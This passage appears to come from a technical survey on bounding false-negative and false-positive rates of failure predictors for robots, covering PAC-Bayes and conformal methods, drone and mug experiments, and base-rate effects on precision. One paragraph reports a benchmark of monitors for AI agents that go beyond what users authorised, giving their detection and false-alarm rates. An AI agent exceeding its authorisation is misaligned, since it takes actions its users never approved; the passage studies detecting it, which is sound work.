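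Assuming only exchangeability also limits conformal methods. According to *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (2025), they can't give informative predictions at error levels below about 1/n because their guarantees have to hold for every exchangeable sequence, including ones that independent sampling would almost never produce.

### Bounding both rates at once

A developer who wants limits on both the FNR and the FPR has to allow for the chance that either limit is wrong, most simply by dividing δ between them. Splitting 5% equally leaves 2.5% for each, which raises the number of failures needed for a 5% limit on the FNR from 59 to 72. An unequal split is better because successes are usually plentiful. With 4.9% for the FNR and 0.1% for the FPR, 59 failures are still enough, and a 5% limit on the FPR takes at least 135 successes.

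More data can't help if the scores of failing and successful runs overlap so much that no single threshold meets the limits on both false negatives and false positives. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) instead uses two thresholds and leaves the cases between them undecided, which a person could then review. The algorithm chooses the thresholds from labelled calibration data and limits the error rate in each class with high confidence. These limits remain valid when the base rate changes, as long as the distribution of cases within each class stays the same.

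In a test on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, the limit on both error rates was 25%. A method with one threshold that capped only the first error rate left the second well above 25%. The method that could leave cases undecided typically kept both rates below the limit. But these rates count only the cases that receive a decision. For a failure predictor, a failing run sent to a reviewer would count as neither a catch nor a miss, so the limit on the false-negative rate would not bound the number of failures the reviewer has to find.

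All of these methods assume that the developer trained the score on other data. If the developer uses the same failures to train the predictor and to bound its error rates, the bound has to account for every predictor that training could have produced, as PAC-Bayes bounds do. A developer with no labelled failures can calibrate only on successes, which bounds the FPR but leaves the FNR unknown.

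## Training a predictor to minimise a bound on each error rate

The order-statistic and conformal methods set a threshold on a score that is already fixed, using failures held out of training. Farid and colleagues instead train a predictor on the same runs they use to certify it. They use a PAC-Bayes bound, which holds however the training algorithm uses those runs, and extend it from overall error to the FNR and the FPR.

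### How a PAC-Bayes bound works

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC-Bayes bound covers a probability distribution over predictors, not just one predictor. The developer chooses a prior distribution, P, before looking at the N training runs. Training then produces a posterior distribution, Q, which favours predictors that do well on those runs. Despite the names, Q doesn't have to come from Bayes' theorem.

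The bound increases with the distance between the two distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) over predictors f drawn from Q. It is zero if training changes nothing, and it grows as training concentrates Q on predictors to which the prior gave low probability. If the prior gives equal probability to 1,000 predictors and training puts all the probability on one of them, the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

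With probability at least 1 − δ over the training runs, every posterior Q satisfies

true error ≤ training error + R

R = √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

Both errors are averages over predictors drawn from Q. The inequality holds for all posteriors at once, so the developer can train by minimising the right-hand side, or try several posteriors with the same prior and keep the one with the lowest bound. With 10,000 runs and δ at 5%, R is 2.0 percentage points when the KL divergence is zero, 2.8 points when it is 6.9 and 22 points when it is 1,000. Training a neural network from an uninformed prior can easily produce a large KL divergence, so Farid and colleagues first train the prior on separate runs.

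Strictly, the guarantee applies to a system that draws a new predictor from Q for every run. A single drawn predictor may be worse than average, although no more than half of the draws can have over twice the average error. In *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Confusion Matrix for Multi-Class Classification*, Morvant, Koço and Ralaivola (2018) note that with two classes, a majority vote of the predictors also has at most twice their average error. In *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2025) use "disintegrated" bounds, which apply to the single predictor drawn. These replace the KL divergence with a term based on ln(Q(f)/P(f)) for that predictor, and δ then accounts for the chance of an unlucky draw as well as unlucky data.

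### From overall error to each rate

To bound overall error, Farid and colleagues apply this theorem with a loss of 1 for each run the predictor gets wrong and 0 for each run it gets right. Their class-conditional bound starts from the weighted error introduced earlier, (1 − λ) × FNR + λ × FPR. This equals the average loss per run if each miss has a loss of (1 − λ)/π and each false alarm has a loss of λ/(1 − π). For example, at λ = 0 and a base rate π of 1%, each miss has a loss of 100. If the predictor misses a fifth of failures, misses make up 0.2% of all runs and the average loss is 0.2, which is the FNR.

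The theorem doesn't apply to these costs directly, because the base rate is unknown and the theorem requires costs between 0 and 1. The proof gets around both problems in four steps:

1. Find lower bounds π_L and s_L on the shares of runs that fail and succeed, which hold with high probability. Dividing by a lower bound instead of the true share can only make the cost too high, which is safe.
2. Divide every cost by C = (1 − λ)/π_L + λ/s_L, which brings it between 0 and 1.
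3. Apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to the scaled cost, then multiply the result by C.
4. Replace the average cost on the training runs with the weighted error observed there, and add an allowance A for the uncertainty in the class shares.

The result is

(1 − λ) × FNR + λ × FPR ≤ observed weighted error + A + C × R

A = (5/3) √[(1 − p) ln(2/δ) / (Np)]

where p is the smaller of π_L and s_L. Setting λ to 0 bounds the FNR, and setting it to 1 bounds the FPR. The theorem as printed in the paper leaves C out of the left side. At λ = 0 it would then bound only the share of all runs that are missed failures. The proof in the appendix keeps C and bounds the rate itself.

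At λ = 0, the scaled cost is 1 for a miss and 0 for everything else. The bound therefore limits missed failures as a share of all runs and divides that limit by a lower bound on the base rate. Farid and colleagues criticise dividing by a small base rate as loose, but their own bound does it too. If we treat the base rate as known, we can compare it with the limit on the FNR that follows from the overall-error bound:

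from overall error: FNR ≤ observed FNR + observed FPR × (1 − π)/π + R/π

class-conditional: FNR ≤ observed FNR + A + R/π

False alarms no longer raise the class-conditional bound on the FNR, which is a large improvement when successes greatly outnumber failures. Both bounds still contain R/π, which becomes very large when failures are rare.

The training algorithm minimises a substitute for the class-conditional bound. Counting errors gives a neural network no gradient to follow, so the researchers use a smooth loss that compares each prediction with whether the run will have failed a set number of steps later. They put extra weight on misses and add R without multiplying it by C. They then calculate the bounds on the FNR and the FPR for the trained posterior. These bounds are valid because the theorem covers every posterior, but training gives the KL divergence less weight than it has in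 the bound on the FNR.

### The drone and mug experiments

The drone's controller chooses one of a fixed set of manoeuvres. The researchers flew each manoeuvre on the real drone, recorded its path with a motion-capture system and replayed the paths in simulation. In the "standard" setting, they placed obstacles at random and the drone flew mostly straight paths. In the "occluded" setting, they hid further obstacles behind the first ones, and the drone flew curved paths that could run into them. They trained the prior on 10,000 simulated environments, used another 10,000 to train the posterior and compute the bounds, and estimated the true error rates from 20,000 more.

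In the second task, a robot arm with a camera on its wrist moved towards three mugs in five steps and tried to lift one. The simulated mugs came from 50 digital models and varied in size. The researchers used three versions of the controller, which they took from different points in its training and named High, Medium and Low after their success rates. They used 5,000 environments for the prior, 5,000 for the posterior and 5,000 for testing.

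The table shows the bounds on overall error and the errors measured in simulation. The last two columns give the highest FNR and FPR that each bound allows, calculated by dividing the bound by the share of runs that fail (for FNR) or succeed (for FPR).

| Setting | Runs that fail | Bound on overall error | Error in simulation | Highest FNR allowed | Highest FPR allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
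| Drone, standard | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 51% | 17% |
| Drone, occluded | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 30% | 32% |
| Mugs, High | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 70% | 10% |
| Mugs, Medium | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 58% | 17% |
| Mugs, Low | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 29% | 28% |

The bounds on overall error are only 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points above the measured errors. But in the standard drone setting, a bound of 12.8% allows the predictor to miss half the crashes, and in the High mug setting it could miss 70% of failures. The paper gives two sets of failure rates for the mug task. The table uses those listed beside the bounds, while the paper's text gives 11.8%, 22.1% and 46.6%. Using the text's figure for the High setting would raise the highest FNR the bound allows from 70% to 74%.

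The researchers plotted the class-conditional bounds for predictors trained with different weights on misses, and reported that the measured rates closely matched the bounds. They don't state the δ they used. At δ = 5%, A and R/π add at least 13 percentage points to the observed FNR in the standard drone setting, even with a KL divergence of zero. A predictor that missed 10% of failures in training would then have an FNR bound of about 24%, well below 51%.

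They also tested the predictors on real robots. In the mug tests, they used 18 mugs in six sets and let each attempt continue after a warning to see how it ended.

| Setting | Trials | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Successes without a warning | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, standard | 15 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 6.7% |
| Drone, occluded | 15 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 13.3% |
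| Mugs, High | 30 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 24 | 6.7% |
| Mugs, Medium | 30 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 13.3% |
| Mugs, Low | 30 | 11 | 1 | 3 | 15 | 13.3% |

Farid and colleagues write that the drone flights validate the bounds, and emphasise that the predictors missed no crashes. The samples are too small to establish much about either claim. One error in 15 flights is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true overall error of up to 28%, more than twice the bound. In the standard setting only two flights would have crashed, so catching both shows only that the FNR is below 78%. Catching all nine crashes in the occluded setting lowers that limit to 28%.

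The same caution applies to the Medium mug setting, where the error on the real robot was slightly above the 13.0% bound. The researchers suggest that the cause was chance or differences between simulated and real camera images. Chance alone could explain it, because a predictor with a true error of exactly 13% would make four or more errors in 30 trials more than half the time.

### Comparison with an ordinary test

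The developer could instead have stopped after training the prior, frozen the network and tested it on the second 10,000 drone environments. If it were wrong on 10% of them, the exact binomial method would give an upper bound of 10.5% on its overall error with 95% confidence. The PAC-Bayes bound adds at least 2.0 points to the measured error at the same confidence level, so the extra training has to reduce that error by about 1.5 points to match the 10.5% bound.

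The training probably changed the predictors very little, and most of what they learned seems to have come from the prior. In the mug task, R is at least 2.8 points at δ = 5%, and the gaps between the bounds and the measured errors are 2.4 to 2.9 points. With gaps that small, the KL divergence must be close to zero, unless the training errors were well below the test errors.

An ordinary test has an even larger advantage for the FNR. About 2,530 of the 10,000 environments in the standard drone setting lead to a crash. If the frozen network missed 10% of these, the exact method would add about 1 percentage point to the observed rate, compared with at least 13 for the class-conditional bound. A PAC-Bayes bound is more attractive when data are too scarce to set some aside for a test, because every run can be used for training. It can also guide training by penalising posteriors that fit the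 data but have a large KL divergence.

### How the bound changes as failures become rarer

Farid and colleagues write that, for a chosen confidence level, a set number of examples from the rarer class is enough to obtain a bound. This is true of A, which depends mainly on Np, roughly the number of runs in the rarer class, but not of R/π, which is proportional to 1/(π√N), apart from a logarithm. If failures become ten times rarer, keeping R/π the same size takes about 100 times as many runs, which contain about ten times as many failures.

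Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs fail and the predictor catches all 100. At δ = 5% and a KL divergence of zero, A is 0.32 and R/π is 2.04, even if the developer knows that the base rate is exactly 1%. The theorem's upper bound on the FNR is then 236%, which is uninformative because the FNR can't exceed 100%.

The developer can get a useful limit by applying the PAC-Bayes theorem to the 100 failures alone. They are independent draws from the failing runs, so the theorem holds with N set to 100, and R becomes 0.17. Atbir and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for each group in a divided dataset, as a step towards their main theorem. If the developer wants the limits for both classes to hold together, δ has to be split between them, which raises the 0.17 to 0.18.

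The next table shows how many failures each approach needs to limit its penalty to 10 percentage points, again with δ at 5% and a KL divergence of zero. For the class-conditional theorem, the table counts only R/π.

| Base rate | Class-conditional theorem: failures | Total runs | Failures alone: failures | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 730 | 1,470 | 330 | 660 |
| 10% | 4,500 | 45,000 | 330 | 3,300 |
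| 1% | 57,000 | 5.7 million | 330 | 33,000 |
| 0.1% | 690,000 | 690 million | 330 | 330,000 |

A fixed number of failures is therefore enough for a bound computed from the failures alone, but not for the theorem in the paper.

Most of the difference comes from the square root in R, which, like Hoeffding's inequality, doesn't account for how little an observed rate varies when the true rate is low. A tighter version of the PAC-Bayes theorem avoids this. It measures the gap between the observed error a and the true error b by

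kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

and limits this to (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ))/N. When the observed error is zero, kl(0‖b) is −ln(1 − b), which is close to b for small b. The limit on the true error is then about R² × 2 instead of R, which is far smaller.

The table applies both versions to the example with 100 failures, none of them missed.

| Method | Limit on FNR |
|---|---|
| Class-conditional theorem | 236% |
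| Failures alone, square-root version | 17% |
| All runs, tighter version, divided by a base rate of 1% | 8.3% |
| Failures alone, tighter version | 5.8% |
| Exact binomial test of a predictor fixed in advance | 3.0% |

With the tighter version, dividing by the base rate loosens the bound only slightly. The 8.3% would rise to about 10% if the developer also had to estimate the base rate from the same runs. These figures assume that training didn't move the posterior away from the prior. A KL divergence of 7 between them would raise the 5.8% to about 12%. The binomial test has no such penalty because the predictor can't be trained on the test failures.

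None of the experiments involved rare failures, since even the best controller failed on about 12% of runs. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that, for a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time, meaningful guarantees are hard to obtain and "may require a large number of training samples". They describe this as a limitation of statistical approaches in general. Every such approach does need enough failures, and 10,000 runs at that success rate contain only about ten failures. But the need for hundreds of millions of runs comes from this bound, as the last row of the table of base rates shows.

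### Other bounds on several kinds of error

In 2012, Morvant and colleagues had already published a PAC-Bayes bound on rates within each class. It applies to the confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier assigns cases from each class to every other class. The theorem limits the operator norm (the largest singular value) of the difference between the observed and true matrices. With two classes, this norm is the larger of the errors in the estimated FNR and FPR.

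For Q classes, the limit is

√[8Q/(m − 8Q) × (KL + ln(m/(4δ)))]

where m is the number of examples in the smallest class. The base rate doesn't appear separately, so a fixed number of failures does give a fixed limit. But the constants are large. With two classes, δ at 5% and a KL divergence of zero, the limit is 109 percentage points for 100 failures and 37 points for 1,000. This earlier bound is therefore useless in the example with 100 failures too, although it improves on the class-conditional theorem when failures are rare enough.

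The main theorem of Atbir and colleagues bounds the error on a worst-case mixture of the classes, in which no class can have more than 1/α times its normal weight. When α equals the base rate of failures, the mixture can consist entirely of failures, so the theorem bounds the worse of the two rates. At that α, the penalty with 100 failures in 10,000 runs is about 28 points. A larger α gives a tighter bound but protects the rare class less. At a base rate of 1% and an α of 0.5, failures can make up at most 2% of the mixture, so a predictor could miss all of them and still have a low worst-case error.

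In one of the paper's simulations, one class stayed at 50 examples while the other grew, and the gap between the bound and the observed risk shrank towards zero. If α is fixed and the normal weights are the class proportions, as in its main experiments, the small class gradually loses its influence on the mixture. The shrinking gap therefore doesn't show that 50 examples are enough to estimate that class's error rate precisely. In tests on four imbalanced datasets, the α that gave the tightest bound did not give the best F-score, so a developer can't choose α just by minimising the bound.

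A developer may also want to change the relative weight of misses and false alarms after training. In *Controlling Multiple Errors Simultaneously with a PAC-Bayes Bound*, Adams, Shawe-Taylor and Guedj prove one bound that covers every weighting at once. They divide the possible results into M types and bound the KL divergence between the observed and true shares of those types. For a failure predictor, the types could be catches, misses, false alarms and true negatives.

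These are shares of all runs, but a limit on the FNR follows from them. The divergence between the observed and true shares splits into three parts: one for the base rate, one for the FNR multiplied by the observed share of failures, and one for the FPR multiplied by the observed share of successes. None of the parts can be negative, so the part for the FNR can't exceed the whole limit. Dividing by the observed share of failures gives

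kl(observed FNR‖true FNR) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(ξ/δ)) / number of failures

where ξ is a quantity that depends on N and M. It grows with the total number of runs, but only its logarithm matters. In the example with 100 failures, none of them missed, this gives an FNR of at most 15% when the KL divergence is zero. A limit on the FPR holds at the same time without splitting δ, and the developer can change the weights later without retraining the predictor or proving a new bound.

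## When only successful runs are available for calibration

All the bounds on the FNR described so far require labelled failures, and many robotics teams have few or none. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* gives two reasons. Making a robot fail can endanger it and its surroundings, and a robot in an open environment can fail in too many ways to collect examples of them all. Successful runs are much easier to obtain, so several recent detectors set their thresholds on successes alone. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee anything about missed failures.

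Suppose a detector's score is a random number, and the developer sets the threshold so that 5% of successful runs exceed it. The FPR is 5%, as intended, but the detector also catches only 5% of failures. Luo and colleagues calibrated on failures instead, and with random scores they found few misses but almost constant false alarms.

### Setting a threshold that changes over time

The simplest method uses each successful run's peak score. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, used it for a surgical robot. Their score measures how far the camera image departs from what a model trained on successful demonstrations predicts, given the robot's recent commands. They had 19 successful calibration runs and wanted an FPR of at most 5%, so they set the threshold at the highest of the 19 peak scores. By the same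 rank argument as for calibration failures, a new successful run's peak exceeds all 19 with probability 1/20.

A constant threshold can be too insensitive if scores normally rise and fall during a task. If successful runs score high while the robot grasps an object, the threshold has to be above that level, and a smaller but abnormal rise earlier in the run goes unnoticed. A conformal band avoids this by comparing each score with what is normal at that step. The developer chooses a limit δ on the FPR, then calculates the band as follows:

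1. Split the successful calibration runs into two groups.
2. At each step t, average the scores of the first group to get μ(t).
3. Choose a scale s(t), which can be constant or can be larger at steps where scores normally vary more.
4. For each of the m runs in the second group, find the largest distance between its score and μ(t) at any step, measured in units of s(t).
5. Sort these m distances and let K be the one in position (m + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
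6. Warn as soon as a new run's score exceeds μ(t) + K × s(t).

Step 4 reduces each run to one number, so the argument about ranks applies again. A new successful run has a largest distance above K with probability at most δ, and it can trigger a warning only if this happens. The guarantee is therefore

P(the score exceeds the threshold at any step | the run succeeds) ≤ δ

This limit covers the whole run, however many steps it has. It assumes that the new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, and it holds on average over possible calibration sets. With 19 runs and the threshold at the highest peak, the installed detector's FPR has a 38% chance of being above 5%. The upper limit on that detector's FPR at 95% confidence is 14.6%.

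The number of runs also restricts the limits a developer can choose. With m runs, the smallest δ the method can guarantee is 1/(m + 1), which is 9.1% for ten runs. For a band, m is the number of runs in the second group only.

If a system warns only when two scores are both too high, the same limit δ on the false-positive rate holds. If either score can trigger a warning, the limit doubles. The surgical detector monitors two camera views separately with a 5% limit for each, so a system that warned when either view's score was too high would have a limit of 10%.

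### What the guarantee costs in missed failures

FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, uses two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. A neural network learns to copy the outputs of another, randomly initialised network on observations from successful runs, and it copies them less accurately on observations unlike the ones it was trained on. The second score measures the controller's uncertainty by sampling many possible movements and calculating how widely they scatter. FIPER sums each score over a window of recent steps.

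The researchers used 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and ten for each of two real ones. They compared three kinds of threshold and averaged the results over the five tasks and target FPRs from 1% to 10%. The last column gives the average time of a correct warning as a share of the maximum run length.

| Threshold | Proof of a limit on FPR | Measured FPR | Failures caught | Time of warning |
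|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal band | yes | 16% | 72% | 47% |
| Constant, from peak scores | yes | 13% | 59% | 45% |
| Set separately at each step | no | 35% | 91% | 30% |

The 91% detection rate mentioned earlier comes from the threshold that limits false alarms at each step but has no guarantee over a whole run. It raises a false alarm on about a third of successful runs. The conformal band halves this false-positive rate but misses 28% of failures instead of 9%.

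Both thresholds with a proof also produced false alarms at rates above their targets, which averaged 5.5%. The researchers point out that many of the test runs used altered objects or positions, which the proof doesn't cover. They also trained the novelty network on the same runs they used for calibration, so those runs would score as less novel than new ones, which makes the threshold too low. With only ten runs for each real task, most of the targets were also below the smallest limit the method can guarantee.

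Successful runs contain no information about which kind of failure will occur, so the FNR can vary widely under the same calibration. Agia shows this with STAC, a detector that compares the movements a controller plans at successive moments and adds up the disagreement between them. He set its threshold at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs. In a simulated task where two robots close a box, STAC caught 99% of failures in a test dominated by erratic behaviour, with an FPR of 6%. It caught only 44% in tests where the robots mostly failed in a consistent way, for example by stalling or drifting off course.

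Agia then added a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, to judge from video whether the robot was making progress. This raised the detection rate in the second set of tests from 44% to 93% and the FPR by 7 percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, the combined system caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. If those ten failures are representative, the FNR is at most 26% with 95% confidence. This limit comes from the test failures, not from the calibration on successes.

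### Detectors trained on failures but calibrated on successes

Training a detector on failures doesn't change what calibration on successful runs guarantees. *SAFE* (2025) monitors vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It trains a small network on both successful and failed runs to convert the model's internal activity into a failure score. Because it calibrates the conformal band only on successful runs, it can guarantee a limit on the FPR but not on the FNR.

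The researchers may have had enough failures to bound both error rates. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks with 50 runs each, they trained on seven tasks and held out 40% of those runs, or 140. OpenVLA, one of the robot models, succeeds about 54% of the time, so the held-out runs would include about 75 successes and 65 failures. Bounding the FNR at 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 failures. However, the researchers also used the held-out runs to choose the detector's settings, so a strict guarantee on either rate would have needed fresh runs.

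SAFE is meant to work on tasks it wasn't trained on, where neither guarantee would apply. On three of five benchmarks, the FPR on new tasks exceeded the chosen limit. The paper plots the detection rates and summarises performance mainly by the area under the ROC curve. On new tasks, the better version of SAFE averaged 0.78 in simulation and scored 0.64 on a real robot.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tested SAFE again alongside their own detector, which, like SAFE, learns from successful and failed runs and calibrates on successful ones. They averaged results over FPR limits of 15%, 20% and 25%. On new tasks in one benchmark, the better version of SAFE had a balanced accuracy of 64% and their detector had 71%. Balanced accuracy doesn't determine the FNR, since a detector with a score of 64% could catch anywhere from 28% to 100% of failures, depending on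 its FPR.

*SAFE* also says that a failure can be declared "with nominal confidence 1−α" when the score is outside the band, where α is the limit on the FPR. It is easy to mistake 1−α for the probability that a flagged run will fail. That probability is the detector's precision, which also depends on the base rate.

### Calibrating on failures instead

Agia writes that a guarantee on detecting failures would require both successful and unsuccessful runs. Strictly, bounding the false-negative rate requires only failed runs, but without successful runs the developer can't tell whether the detector meets the bound by warning on almost every run.

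*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calibrates on failures. A person watches a robot's runs and stops any that become unsafe. The method stores the robot's state at that moment and warns when a new run comes close enough to any stored state. Conformal prediction sets the distance so that, on average over possible sets of stored failures, the system misses at most a chosen share of unsafe runs.

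The method doesn't need a separate calibration set, which helps when a developer has only about 25 failures. The guarantee still holds if the warning comes only when the person would have stopped the run. To get earlier warnings, the developer can store the state from several steps before that moment.

### Where the failures could come from

Feldman and colleagues suggest taking failures from past operation or from simulation. Failures from past operation are real, but they accumulate slowly if the robot is reliable, and they may no longer be representative after the controller changes. Developers can produce failures faster by using simulation, testing in harder settings or inducing faults. A bound on the FNR then depends on whether those failures get the same scores as failures in use.

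Suppose the scores of failures in use follow N(2,1), but the collected failures are easier to detect and their scores follow N(3,1). A threshold that misses 5% of the collected failures misses 26% of those in use. If the collected failures are instead harder to detect than those in use, the threshold still misses at most 5% of failures in use, but it is lower than necessary and causes extra false alarms.

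**Simulation** lets the controller make its own mistakes without damaging anything. The mix of failures should be realistic if the simulated conditions match those in use, so Feldman and colleagues recommend matching the starting states. The images and physics also have to be realistic enough to produce the same scores as real runs would. One of the simulators used to test SAFE reproduces real robots' success rates well, but its failing runs may still look different to a detector. In Agia's tests, the vision-language model was more accurate on real video than on simulated video, perhaps because the simulated images were less like its training images.

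**Harder test settings** use the real controller, and possibly the real robot, under conditions that make failure more likely. In FIPER's block-sorting task, changing the block sizes and box positions lowered the success rate from 89% to 57%. The test included 100 ordinary runs and 300 altered ones, so about 92% of its failures came from altered settings. One of FIPER's two scores measures how unfamiliar the observations are, so these failures are likely to score higher than failures in ordinary settings. A threshold calibrated on them could therefore miss more ordinary failures than the bound allows. The bound would be more credible for a robot that often encounters altered objects in use.

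**Deliberately induced faults** give the developer the most control over which failures occur. Huang and colleagues tested their surgical detector on 90 natural failures and 230 induced ones. To induce failures, they forced the gripper open, changed how far the robot moved in response to commands, displaced tissue, froze the camera and added simulated blood to the images. Using the wrist camera, the detector caught 95.6% of the 320 failures, missing about 14, with an FPR of 2.5%. If all the misses were natural failures, the FNR for natural failures would be about 16%, so the overall figure isn't enough to judge performance on them.

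Some induced faults may also be unusually easy to detect. The surgical detector checks whether the images match the robot's commands, and changing how the robot responds to commands creates a mismatch. If the controller commands the wrong movement and the robot carries it out correctly, there may be no mismatch to detect. *SAFECAST* (2026) includes deliberately perturbed runs in training and calibration, which improves detection under changed conditions but doesn't restore the formal guarantee for arbitrary changes.

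With both harder settings and induced faults, the experimenter also decides how common each kind of failure is. In FIPER's rope-folding task, eight of the ten failures came from moving the rope and two from twisting it. Suppose a detector misses 2% of the failures caused by moving the rope and 40% of those caused by twisting it. Its FNR would be about 10% in that test, but about 32% if twisting caused eight of the ten failures.

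A developer who doesn't know the mix of failures can test each kind separately. If the FNR is at most 5% for every kind, it is at most 5% for any mix of them. Showing this at 95% confidence for each kind, with a detector fixed in advance, takes at least 59 failures per kind, or 1,180 for the twenty kinds in the surgical tests. The limit wouldn't cover a kind of failure that nobody thought to induce.

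## What bounded rates promise about missed failures and false alarms in use

Suppose a developer has shown that a predictor's FNR is at most a and its FPR is at most b. An operator who knows something about the base rate can then bound how many failures will come without a warning and how many warnings will be correct.

### What follows from the two bounds

Overall error is a weighted average of the two rates, so it can't exceed the larger of them. At every base rate

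overall error ≤ πa + (1 − π)b ≤ max(a, b)

With both bounds at 5%, the overall error is at most 5% however common failures are.

Missed failures make up π × FNR of all runs, which is at most πa. If 1% of runs fail and a is 5%, the long-run average should be at most 5 missed failures per 10,000 runs. If the average is exactly 5, about 3% of batches of 10,000 runs would contain ten or more.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, recommend a calculation of the same form after reviewing 210 benchmarks. To estimate how often a harm will occur, they multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real requests that are harmful. The estimate needs both the benchmark, which gives the first share, and records of use, which give the second.

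The bounds also limit precision. Catches make up at least π(1 − a) of all runs and false alarms at most (1 − π)b. More catches raise precision and more false alarms lower it, so

precision ≥ π(1 − a) / [π(1 − a) + (1 − π)b]

Similarly, among runs without a warning, the share that go on to fail is at most πa / [πa + (1 − π)(1 − b)].

The limit of max(a, b) on overall error holds at any base rate. Limiting missed failures requires an upper limit on the base rate, and guaranteeing a minimum precision requires a lower limit. An operator who knows only that at most 1% of runs fail can therefore limit missed failures but can't guarantee a minimum precision, because the true base rate might be one in a million.

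If the bounds on the FNR and the FPR can be wrong with probabilities δ₁ and δ₂, both hold with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂. Scott, Bellala and Willett (2009) use this in *The False Discovery Rate for Statistical Pattern Recognition* to prove a pair of limits with probability 1 − 2δ. Two bounds with 95% confidence therefore give 90% confidence in the pair, even if both come from the same data. Using independent data for each bound raises this only to 90.25%.

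Once both bounds hold, the limits above follow by arithmetic, so an operator can calculate precision at a hundred base rates without lowering the confidence level. An operator who estimates the base rate from data also has to allow for the chance that the estimate is wrong.

Some methods, such as conformal calibration, bound the two rates only on average over possible calibration sets. The limits on overall error and missed failures then also hold on average, because both quantities are weighted sums of the two rates. Precision is a ratio, so its average over calibration sets can fall below its limit. But if many separately calibrated predictors each handled the same number of runs, the share of correct warnings among all their warnings would meet that limit.

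### 10,000 runs at four base rates

The table shows what to expect from a predictor whose FNR and FPR are both exactly 5%.

| Base rate | Failures | Missed | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 150 | 2,850 | 350 | 89% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 100 | 5 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |

Every row has 500 errors, so the overall error is always 5%. As failures become rarer, missed failures fall from 150 to less than one, while false alarms rise. At a base rate of 0.1%, a reviewer has to check about 54 warnings to find one failing run.

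The predictor is still informative. At a base rate of 1%, a warning raises the probability of failure to 16%, and the absence of a warning lowers it to about 0.05%.

One of the monitors in *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI agents that go beyond what their users authorised, comes close to this example. This monitor, a language model that judges the agent's actions, had a recall of 95.4% and an FPR of 5.6%. In the test set, 8.1% of sessions were rogue, so its precision was 60%. The paper treats 8.1% as a realistic rate, but if only 1% of sessions were rogue, precision would be about 15%. A second monitor, which looks for fixed patterns, caught 86% of rogue sessions with an FPR of 78%. Its precision was 8.9%, barely better than the 8.1% expected from picking sessions at random.

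### How low the false-positive rate has to be

At least half of the warnings are correct when catches are at least as common as false alarms, or π(1 − FNR) ≥ (1 − π)FPR. Solving for the FPR gives

FPR ≤ (1 − FNR) × π / (1 − π)

If the FNR is 5% and at least half of alarms must be real failures, the FPR can be as high as 41% when 30% of runs fail. The limit drops to 10.6% when 10% fail, 0.96% when 1% fail and 0.095% when 0.1% fail. When failures are rare, the FPR has to be slightly below the base rate.

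Catching more failures hardly improves precision. At a base rate of 1%, with the FNR and FPR both at 5%, precision is 16.1%. Lowering the FNR to zero raises it only to 16.8%, while lowering the FPR to 0.5% instead raises it to 66%.

Proving such a low FPR takes a manageable amount of data, because successful runs are plentiful when failures are rare. With a predictor fixed in advance and 95% confidence, 311 successful runs without a false alarm are enough for the limit of 0.96%, and 3,149 for 0.095%. Finding a score that separates the classes well enough is harder. If the scores of failing and successful runs follow normal distributions with the same spread, an FNR and FPR of 5% each require the two means to be 3.3 standard deviations apart. Keeping the FNR at 5% and making half of the warnings correct requires a gap of about 4.0 standard deviations at a base rate of 1%, and 4.7 at 0.1%.

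Whether a precision below one half is acceptable depends on what each warning triggers. At a base rate of 1%, a predictor with false-negative and false-positive rates of 5% gives 5.2 false alarms per catch, so acting on its warnings is worthwhile if the benefit of catching a failure is more than 5.2 times the harm of a false alarm. When the next check takes little effort, much lower precision can be enough. In Anthropic's search for break-ins, fewer than one in a million of the transcripts flagged by the first scan came from a known incident (counting each run as one transcript), but a second automated scan did most of the remaining checking.

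### The likelihood-ratio argument about rare violence

False alarms can also do serious harm, as when a court detains someone because a tool wrongly labels them dangerous. Pollanen (2026) argues in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* that the tools US courts use before trial can't predict violence well enough for most of their "dangerous" labels to be correct.

The argument uses the likelihood ratio of a warning, (1 − FNR)/FPR, which is how many times as often the tool flags people who will be rearrested for violence as people who won't. For a precision of at least α, this ratio must satisfy

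(1 − FNR) / FPR ≥ [α / (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) / π]

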